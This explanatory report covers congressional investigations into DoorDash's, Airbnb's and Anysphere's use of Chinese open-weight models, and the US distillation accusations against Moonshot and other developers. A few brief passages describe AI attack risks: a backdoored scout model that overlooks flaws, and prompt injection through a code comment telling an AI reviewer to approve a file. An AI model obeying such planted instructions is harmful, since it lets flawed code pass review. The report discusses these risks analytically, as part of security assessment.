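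Fang, like Airbnb's Brian Chesky, had made a public statement that the committees could cite. Twenty-five days later, the chairmen wrote to Tony Xu, DoorDash's chief executive.

### Kimi as scout, Fable as reviewer

At most software companies, programmers who want to change a product submit their code for colleagues to check. DoorDash had built an AI agent to do part of this checking. Yarger and Rogal (2026), in *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, explain that engineers often ignore such tools because the comments are noisy and generic. Yarger and Rogal wanted a tool that would comment only when the comment would be useful. By May the agent was reviewing more than 10,000 changes a week at about $3 each, according to *Building a production AI code review agent with high engineer acceptance*, ZenML's summary of their article.

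The agent first uses a model called the scout to read the change and flag anything suspicious. Reviewer models then investigate the strongest leads and drop the ones that turn out to be wrong. For example, if an engineer rewrites the code that charges customers, the scout might flag that tapping the order button twice could charge someone twice. A reviewer would then read the surrounding code and might find that another part of the program already blocks the second charge.

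Kimi searched a large amount of material for possible leads, and Fable, a much more expensive model, reviewed them. The cheaper model could do the search because it only had to flag possibilities and didn't make the final decision.

This arrangement guards against false alarms better than missed problems, because Fable can reject a bad lead from Kimi but is much less likely to look into a flaw that Kimi never flagged. Nobody has shown that Kimi has a backdoor, but one that made it overlook certain flaws could do some damage even with a trustworthy reviewer.

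### What DashBench found

DoorDash described its test, DashBench, in an article called *How we learned to trust our AI code reviewer at DoorDash*. The company selected 105 of about 1,000 past code changes and had different combinations of models review them. Some of the changes had later needed urgent fixes. Others had almost nothing wrong with them, and DoorDash included these to catch models that report problems in good code. To decide which reported problems were real, DoorDash compared the judgments of the engineers who wrote the code, the original findings and the verdicts of an AI judge. People settled the disagreements.

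The scores give a critical problem eight times the weight of a minor one. Recall is the share of the known real problems that a combination found, and precision is the share of its reported problems that were real.

| Scout and reviewer | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 | 65.2% | 89.2% | $3.81 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 53.6% | 87.0% | $3.91 |
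| Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.8 | 45.8% | 82.3% | $2.35 |
| Opus 4.8 with no scout | 20.2% | 89.8% | $0.65 |

Kimi and Fable found more problems for less money, but the difference in cost was only ten cents per change. At 10,000 changes a week, that is about $1,000.

Most of the improvement probably came from Fable. When DoorDash kept Opus as the reviewer and replaced Sonnet with the Chinese model Kimi as the scout, the cost fell by 40%, but recall and precision fell too. Replacing Opus with Fable, a more expensive American model, then raised both scores and used up nearly all of the savings. DoorDash reported no results for Sonnet with Fable, which would have shown how much Kimi contributed. Kimi did do better than Sonnet on critical problems, finding 29 of the 40 when paired with Opus, compared with 25 for Sonnet and Opus.

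DoorDash also reported no results for an American open-weight scout, so the test can't show whether the company needed a Chinese model, which is what the committees most wanted to know. The test also provides little evidence about whether Kimi is safe to use, because DashBench measures how well a model finds mistakes in DoorDash's code, and only eight of the 105 changes involved security or privacy.

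### The seven requests

In their July 31 letter, the two House committees told DoorDash that a meaningful evaluation must go beyond "benchmark performance and cost". Their seven requests show what else they thought a company should check.

The first request was for a list of every model from a Chinese or Chinese-controlled developer that DoorDash or a subsidiary had evaluated or used since January 1, 2025, including in early testing. Airbnb had to list only the models it was using or evaluating at the time. For each model, DoorDash had to give the version, any modifications, the purpose and date of first use, where it ran and where the company had obtained it.

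The chairmen also asked for each model's cryptographic hash, if DoorDash had one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. By comparing hashes, DoorDash could confirm that its copy of Kimi matched the one Moonshot published. This would reveal tampering after publication but not a backdoor that Moonshot itself had put in.

The inventory might omit some models of Chinese origin. DoorDash had tested Composer 2.5 as a scout, and that model is from the same series as Anysphere's Composer 2, which is based on Kimi. If Composer 2.5 was also built on a Chinese model, DoorDash might have left it off the list because it didn't know, or because it reasonably considered Anysphere the developer.

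The second request covered DashBench's methods and results, including any analysis of contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test material in training. Contamination seems unlikely because the test used DoorDash's own past code. The chairmen also asked about data leakage, which is a more realistic worry. ZenML reports that DoorDash drew some of the agent's review instructions from past code changes. If any of those changes were also in the test, the instructions might have given the agent hints, though the hints would probably have helped all the combinations.

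Under security testing, the chairmen listed risks such as insecure code, leaked data, behavior that depends on a trigger, and prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent. For example, a programmer could add a comment to a file telling the AI reviewer to approve it. For any risk it had not tested for, DoorDash was to say whether it had considered the risk irrelevant, relied on someone else's tests, accepted the risk or dealt with it another way. The chairmen had not given Airbnb these options in April. A company that runs Kimi could now answer that it had dealt with the risk of leaks by running the model without internet access.

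The fourth request was for risk assessments, approvals and internal communications about choosing, keeping or replacing Chinese models. The chairmen asked specifically about Moonshot's investors, its obligations under Chinese law and possible American sanctions. They noted that on June 8 the Department of War had put Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, on its list of Chinese military companies, but acknowledged that the listing did not prohibit private companies from using Moonshot's models.

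The committees also asked DoorDash for each model's requests, tokens and costs by month and business function, its reasons for choosing the model, and any plan to replace it. The model behind the code reviewer should be fairly easy to replace, because DoorDash designed the reviewer to work with any model and can rerun DashBench after a swap. Models with other uses may be harder to replace. IANS reported that DoorDash later told the committees it could take six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system.

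The sixth request covered the company's general rules for acquiring and using outside AI models. Those rules would show whether DoorDash had a standard procedure for checking a developer or had left the decision to the engineers who wanted the model.

Finally, the chairmen asked when DoorDash had learned of the accusations against Moonshot, what it had done in response and who decided whether to keep using Kimi. The question was fair because American AI companies had publicly accused Moonshot of distillation in February. The White House accused Moonshot of using Fable to develop Kimi K3 only on July 22, more than two weeks after Fang wrote his post, and DoorDash was using the earlier K2.6.

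The chairmen considered these questions "particularly significant" because DoorDash was using Moonshot's model alongside one from a company Moonshot had allegedly copied. They did not explain why using the two together mattered. They may have worried that Fable's answers could reach Moonshot through Kimi, but that could happen only if DoorDash used Moonshot's own API and fed Fable's answers back to Kimi. In DoorDash's design, the work passes from Kimi, the scout, to Fable, the reviewer.

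DoorDash had two weeks to produce the documents, until August 14, and three weeks to give an in-person briefing, until August 21. Airbnb and Anysphere had been given the same amount of time in April. Most of the requests to DoorDash were narrower in form. The chairmen often asked for "documents sufficient to" describe something, whereas they had repeatedly asked Airbnb for "all documents and communications".

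They were more specific about the briefing than in April, when they had asked only for "appropriate personnel". They now wanted the people responsible for AI infrastructure, software security, model evaluation, procurement, and legal or compliance review. An engineer who could explain Kimi's test scores might not know whether anyone had looked into Moonshot's owners.

According to ComplexDiscovery, neither DoorDash nor the committees had said publicly by August 17 whether the company had delivered any documents. The foreword to the November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China lists briefings from all three companies, including DoorDash, but gives no dates.

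### A milder position than in April

The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) had warned of "three categories of severe risk" in their April letter to Airbnb and described Chinese open-weight models as a way to redistribute "stolen capabilities". The chairmen wrote that American companies that adopted these models were "not simply choosing a cheaper tool".

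By July the lawmakers accepted that a company might have good practical reasons to use a Chinese model. They told DoorDash that such models could perform competitively, cost less, be easier to customize and reduce dependence on a few proprietary suppliers. They still considered growing reliance on Chinese developers a national security problem, but they now favored "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". That approach would allow a support chatbot or a code reviewer to be treated differently from software that runs a power grid.

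Their position on distillation also became more careful. In April, according to the House Select Committee on China, they had told Anysphere that Chinese developers were copying American models' abilities without the safeguards, and that the results could reach terrorists and hostile states. In July they wrote that evidence of unauthorized distillation "would not, on its own, establish" that a model contained malicious code, compromised weights or another technical defect, though it was still relevant to how far a company should trust the developer.

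Both positions can be right, because a distilled model without strong safeguards may help a criminal who downloads it and still work well for DoorDash. But the July version is much more useful to a company deciding what to do about a model it already runs, because it separates doubts about the supplier from evidence of a fault in the software.

The chairmen also dropped their earlier arguments about censorship, which had come first in the Airbnb letter, and about the jailbreak and coding tests on DeepSeek's models. Neither would have been very persuasive in a letter about a code reviewer built on Kimi.

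The chairmen did not explain the change in tone. Three months of discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere probably contributed, since they presented the advantages of open weights as something the investigation had shown. The chairmen may also have noticed the growing opposition to restrictions. In footnotes, they cited two Politico stories from the previous ten days, one about large technology companies defending open-weight models and the other about startup founders urging President Trump not to cut off Chinese ones.

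### "Scrutinize" or "reduce"

The two committees' press releases quote the letter's main policy sentence differently. The House Committee on Homeland Security quotes the chairmen as writing that an effective federal approach should "scrutinize U.S. companies' reliance on PRC-developed models and strengthen" American open-weight alternatives. The House Select Committee on China, in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), quotes them as writing that the approach should "reduce" that reliance "by strengthening" the alternatives.

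The letter uses the word "scrutinize", not "reduce". The Select Committee's staff most likely copied the sentence from another draft, but the difference matters because a government that scrutinizes companies' reliance on Chinese models might decide that some uses are harmless. "Reduce" implies that companies should rely on the models less, although the chairmen wrote in the next sentence that they were still establishing the facts.

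The Select Committee's release was also harsher in other ways. Its headline ended with "A Recipe for Risk", and the release said that open-weight models "lack guardrails" against misuse, a criticism that, as written, also applies to American open-weight models.

### The reactions

DoorDash signaled that it would cooperate. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company "proudly supports American AI leadership" and looked forward to discussing its safe and responsible use of AI, including "American-developed frontier models and open-weight models". The statement did not mention Kimi, Moonshot or China.

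The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the request "politically driven" in its headline on August 2. In the newspaper's *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said that American politicians were acting partly to protect their country's leading AI companies. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, called the investigation "brazen interference in companies' normal commercial decisions" and warned that it could raise costs for American companies and consumers.

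Li's charge fits the letter poorly, because the chairmen wanted cheaper and better American open-weight models, which would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI much as Kimi does. Xiang's point about costs is stronger. DoorDash's engineers and lawyers had to spend time answering seven detailed requests. According to DashBench's figures, switching from Kimi back to Sonnet as the scout for Opus would also add $1.56 to the cost of each review, though the chairmen had not told DoorDash to stop using Kimi.

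## The accusation that Chinese models were copied from American ones

American companies and officials had been making similar accusations against Chinese developers for more than a year when the chairmen asked DoorDash how it had responded to the accusations against Moonshot. In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Anthropic gave the first detailed numbers a year later.

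### Anthropic's February report

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers got around this through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

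| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

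MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

Anthropic published these counts, an outline of its methods and an approximation of one typical prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic said hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of this harmless-looking prompt tens of thousands of times. Anthropic did not publish logs or account records, so outsiders cannot check how it matched the accounts to the companies.

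There is also better evidence of who sent the prompts than of how they used the answers. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax, which Anthropic caught before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic competes with all three companies, supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and used the report to argue for them. But OpenAI and Google also reported such attacks that month, and Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

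### What a model can learn from another model's answers

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described the original form of distillation in 2015. In this method, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each possible next word. After the words "The refund was", a teacher might give "issued" a probability of 60%, "delayed" 25%, and thousands of other words much less. An API customer usually sees only the chosen word, not these probabilities.

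Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, thinks "synthetic data", meaning training text written by a model, is a better name for what developers collect through an API (Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*).

A student model can still learn a lot from such text. A worked solution to a programming problem shows the student which file to open first, when to run a test and what to do when the test fails. The teacher can also write practice problems and grade the student's attempts, and DeepSeek apparently used Claude as a grader.

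The reasoning a model writes before it answers is especially useful for training other models, and American companies often hide it. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result might differ from Claude's original reasoning, but it would still be a worked example.

The student does not get the teacher's weights or training data, and it learns only from answers to the questions its developer asked. Those answers also cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model in training has to make those attempts itself, and Lambert notes that generating them takes most of the computing power. Some teachers' answers also unexpectedly make a student worse.

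Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. One of Olmo 3's later training stages used 20 billion tokens, so he thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

On the same assumption, Moonshot's share was 34 billion to 85 billion tokens. Even the higher figure would be only about half a percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train the original Kimi K2. But that percentage is a poor measure of how much of Kimi's ability came from Claude, since a small set of good examples late in training can change a model's behavior more than a much larger amount of ordinary web text.

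Moonshot could measure the effect properly only by training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two. Outsiders cannot do this because they don't have the training data. They can look for answers that sound like Claude's, but chatbot text is all over the web, and a developer that collects web pages will pick some up by accident. The effect also differs from skill to skill, so there may be no single percentage that describes it. Lambert says distillation can help enormously with a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own.

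### The White House memorandum

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent federal departments National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable.

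Kratsios wrote that the government had information about these campaigns, but he apparently did not publish it. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and the use of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Anthropic had reported similar activity two months earlier, so the memo may have been based partly on the companies' findings.

Kratsios wrote in the memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that he thought they could still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers could deliberately remove safety measures. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he doubted the models' abilities would last as American companies got better at detecting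 distillation.

### Kimi K3 and Fable

Kratsios made a more specific accusation on July 22, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). He did not describe that information in the post.

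Moonshot had apparently already denied similar rumors, saying that K3 had an original architecture and was not a product of distillation, according to a news aggregator's summary, *Moonshot AI Denies Distillation Rumors for 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Model*. But an original architecture does not rule out distillation. Architecture is the design of the network, such as how its layers connect, while distillation concerns the data the network learns from, which could include Claude's answers.

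China's Commerce Ministry argued on July 27 that the accusers had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the release of American models and Chinese ones, according to CSET's translation. Fable came out in June (Nusca, 2026, *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI's growing industrial distillation problem*), and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Anthropic withdrew Fable for part of that time after the US Commerce Department's order of June 12, but it was back by July 6, when DoorDash was using it.

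Moonshot therefore had at most about six weeks, with an interruption, to use Fable. That is too short to plan and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, so Fable cannot be the source of most of K3's ability. But the last stages of training can be much shorter, and MiniMax had reportedly needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new Claude model. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished K3. It could also have used answers from older Claude models long before Fable existed.

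K3's test results are also inconclusive. It scored close to Fable on popular benchmarks, but the British and American AI testing institutes found it much weaker at hacking than other leading models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it lagged in mathematics too, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. A model trained on a rival's answers to popular kinds of tasks might well do worse on other kinds, but so might a model whose developer had concentrated its own training on the popular ones.

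Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, played down distillation's role in Kimi's progress. She told the German broadcaster DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources.

### The September advisory

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

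The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and why. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory repeats the accusation that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and says Moonshot distilled 18 American models in all. Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, that it was a MiniMax product.

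The claim about Alibaba matters most for Airbnb. In April the committees offered no specific evidence that Alibaba had distilled anything, but the agencies later wrote that in late 2025 it had used answers from Claude and GPT-5 to make Qwen better at customer service and at working as an agent. Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Airbnb launched its customer service agent earlier in 2025, so the first version of Qwen it used probably came before the alleged copying, though a later one might not have.

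The advisory is more detailed than anything the government had published before, but neither SecureWorld's nor CyberScoop's coverage of it mentions logs or training records that an outsider could check. Some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, were already in Anthropic's report. The agencies may have confirmed them independently or taken them from Anthropic.

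According to SecureWorld's summary, the campaign contributed to the training of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and its targets included Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four models came out. The agencies presumably meant later versions of V3 and R1. If so, the list of targets does not show how DeepSeek built the models that made it famous.

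The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They did not give a corrected figure.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing the companies. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported.

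### The main reason or one factor among several

The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". This claim goes well beyond saying that the companies collected answers from American models, and many outside researchers doubt it.

Lambert thought Anthropic was right to be concerned but did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese developers' abilities. He pointed to their published research, which shows excellent systems for reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that answers from leading models give a student model a very good start in learning to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Both wrote before the September advisory made its claims.

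Some companies may also need distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers such as Moonshot distill because they lack good data, while developers inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. The article noted that Anthropic had not yet caught any of the large companies distilling. The accusations against Alibaba weaken that contrast, although Alibaba could have distilled Claude without needing to.

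The evidence that is easiest to check came from the Chinese researchers themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for a November story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model further. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

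These papers show that Chinese models were trained on American models' answers, which Anthropic's account data could not show directly. But the authors described their work openly, and the Shanghai project was tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic reported. The papers do not show that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu that some collection of American models' answers could amount to intellectual property theft, according to Reuters. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations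 disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second view fits the public evidence better. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time and money, especially on coding and tool use, but a company that can train a model as large as K3 must be able to do a lot without Claude. The government may have better evidence that it has not released.

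China's Commerce Ministry also accused the Americans of a double standard, saying that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. One clear example is the American developer Thinking Machines, which used text generated by Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia points out that this was lawful, whereas American companies' terms prohibit the equivalent use of GPT or Claude. Distillation therefore happens in both countries, but Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to do it.

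### What the law covers

CyberScoop described the alleged distillation as illegal, while Reuters stated that distillation is not illegal. No US law bans the technique, but a developer may break the law by how it obtains the other model's answers.

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. If a proxy service opened the account, however, the developer might argue that it never agreed to the terms. An American court's judgment would also be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and money are in China. Closing the accounts is much quicker than suing, but the proxy services soon open new ones.

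Trade secret law could apply more broadly. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids using "improper means" to obtain valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A Chinese developer would argue that it studied a product anyone could buy, and that answers sold to millions of customers are not secret. Anthropic could reply that the developer lied to get access and tried to extract reasoning that Anthropic hides.

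There is some precedent for treating a large collection of answers as a secret even when each answer is publicly available. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a rival's public website. A federal appeals court held that although anyone could look up a single quote, taking so many could amount to stealing the database behind them. A language model has no such database of stored answers, so a court might not extend this reasoning to distillation.

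Copyright is probably the weakest basis for a claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so most of Claude's answers probably aren't copyrighted. American developers are also defending their own use of authors' and publishers' work in training. In June 2025, a federal judge agreed with Anthropic that training on books was fair use, although he did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. If a developer may train on a novelist's book without permission, it is hard to see why training on a chatbot's answer would infringe copyright.

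In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a more direct response, a bill that would identify companies that extract American models' abilities and allow sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

### What follows for a company that uses the models

A company does not break Anthropic's terms just by downloading and running Kimi, even if Moonshot broke them, because running the model does not involve collecting Claude's answers or training anything on them. Anysphere has to be more careful than Airbnb because it trains its own models, and using Claude's answers in that training could break the terms.

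Trade secret law poses a more remote risk. It can apply to someone who uses a secret while having reason to know that another person obtained it improperly. After the White House's accusation in July, a company could hardly say it had never heard of the problem, so the chairmen's question about when DoorDash learned of the accusations has some legal significance. But Anthropic would have to identify a particular secret inside Kimi's weights and show that DoorDash had used it, and even researchers struggle to tell which abilities came from distillation. Anthropic would also be suing a customer, since DoorDash was paying to use Fable.

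Sanctions on a Chinese model's developer would probably cause a company that uses the model more trouble than a lawsuit from Anthropic. Sanctions could affect the company's license, its hosting provider or its access to later versions. If distillation matters as much as officials in Washington believe, better defenses at American AI developers could also slow the improvement of Chinese models.

The accusation is little help in judging whether a model is safe to use, and the chairmen conceded to DoorDash that distillation alone would not prove a defect. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A company can test a model's safeguards directly, even if it doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

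The countermeasures could also affect companies that use only American models. The September advisory recommends that American developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A company that sends Claude thousands of similar coding requests a day might look much like a distiller. If Anthropic's systems mistook it for one, the company could get worse answers without knowing why.

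## November 2026: what the joint report found

On November 20, 2026, the two committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on their investigation. The House Select Committee on China announced it under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". President Trump had returned hours earlier from a notably friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

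"Addicted" implies that American companies depend on the models, and "trying" implies that China wants them to. Dependence isn't evidence of a plan, because a company can come to depend on a supplier that never intended it. The report's five findings differ a lot in how much they support either claim.

In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee say they consulted cybersecurity executives and "frontier AI developers", meaning companies that build the most advanced models. They don't name the developers, but most American frontier developers compete with the Chinese models. The report has two public annexes, one on Chinese state support for AI developers and one on Z.ai (which the committees call Zhipu) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. It also has a classified annex.

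The committees describe Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They picked Airbnb and DoorDash after the companies' executives praised Chinese models in public, and Anysphere after an outside developer found Kimi inside its product. Companies chosen this way can show how a business uses Chinese models but not how many businesses do. Bot Mutiny's writer read roughly the first 20 pages of the report and found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law.

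### What the companies disclosed

Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for customer support. One is part of an AI assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The summaries had attracted much less attention than the assistant, but they cover more cases, and recorded support calls can contain a lot of personal information.

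The figure for the assistant does not measure Qwen's share of the work. If the assistant still combines several models, Qwen may handle only some steps of each exchange.

According to Bot Mutiny, the models run on "US-based service provider infrastructure". Airbnb therefore seems to use an outside company's machines. It could be renting servers or paying an inference provider to run the models, but in both cases Alibaba does not receive the guests' messages.

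DoorDash told the committees more than it had said in public, where it had mostly discussed Kimi. It said its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. A family is a group of related models, such as several sizes of the same release. Twenty-five is a lot for about six developers, so DoorDash probably counted successive generations of models such as Qwen as separate families.

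DoorDash defined "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, which is a low bar. At 10,000 code changes a week and $3.81 each, the costs of the company's AI code reviewer would reach $5,000 in about a day, although much of that would pay for Anthropic's Fable. All 25 families could have met the threshold with a total of $125,000. The count is good evidence that DoorDash's engineers used Chinese models for many different jobs, but some of those jobs may have been small. Smalley mentions customer assistance, coding and taking inventory as uses among the three companies.

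DoorDash also estimated how long it would take to stop using the models, which is the most direct evidence on dependence. It said replacing one model, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

The difference probably comes from what engineers have built around each model. If a model only drafts comments for a person to read, engineers can send the same requests to another model and check that the comments are still good. If DoorDash has fine-tuned a model and other programs act on its output, its engineers have to train a replacement and test everything connected to it.

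The chairmen write in the foreword that replacing such models "can take months of work", and IANS opened its story with the six-month estimate. Both are accurate, but they describe the hardest case. For most of its uses, DoorDash could have replaced its Chinese model quickly.

The committees' account of Anysphere mostly confirmed what the public already knew about Composer 2 and its Moonshot base model. The committees cited press coverage and Anysphere's technical report for this.

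Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one. IANS reported that the committees acknowledged a company is much less likely to expose its users' data to China if it hosts the models on American servers. For Airbnb at least, this largely answers Moolenaar's April warning about data collection, but not the concerns about dependence and how the models behave.

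### Use that is hard to track

The committees' first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. They report that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models, presumably Hugging Face.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company with 50 servers that each fetch the weights at startup can generate 50 downloads in a morning. Another company might download the same model once, copy it internally and use it to answer millions of customers. The site also serves students, hobbyists and companies all over the world, so the 41% does not measure use "across the American economy", the phrase used in the finding.

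Reuters also reported that the three models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. That is closer to a measure of actual use, but OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models to save money. Both figures are consistent with data from the expense-management company Ramp, which suggested in July that most businesses buying AI still paid Anthropic or OpenAI.

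The evidence that use is hard to track is much stronger, and it comes from the companies themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so nobody could have discovered their use of the models by looking for payments. Two congressional committees had to investigate to learn that DoorDash had deployed 25 model families. Other companies could easily be using Chinese models without ever having mentioned them in public.

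This finding does little to support the accusation that China planned the dependence. A supplier that wanted power over particular customers would normally want to know who they were, and Alibaba cannot see who downloads Qwen from another company's website and uses it. The Chinese government may know little more than the US government about which American companies rely on these models. It could still gain influence over them as a group by controlling what Chinese developers publish next.

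### The missing American alternative

The second finding was that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, customizable and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, and six of the nine models above it were Chinese.

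American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling, according to Reuters. Chesky said in May that Airbnb used American open models alongside Chinese ones. The market changes quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major American developer returned to open weights in the six weeks before its September edition.

A general ranking is also only a rough guide to what a company needs. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points lower than the best closed one on a benchmark index and cost 60% as much, and that both open and closed models could do tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. Summarizing a support call takes a person a few minutes. If the gap between the best closed and open models hardly matters for that job, an American model in tenth place might do it well too.

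It would still have to be cheap to run and easy to fine-tune, and the ranking doesn't measure either. The companies' own tests would be better evidence. The committees reviewed "internal evaluation records", and a comparison by Airbnb of Qwen and an American open-weight model on real support cases would do much to settle the question.

This finding is enough to explain why Chinese models spread, even if Beijing had no plan to spread them. The chairmen themselves write that such technology "spreads because it solves real problems for real customers". American developers could have met the demand for cheap models that companies can modify, but they mostly focused on closed ones.

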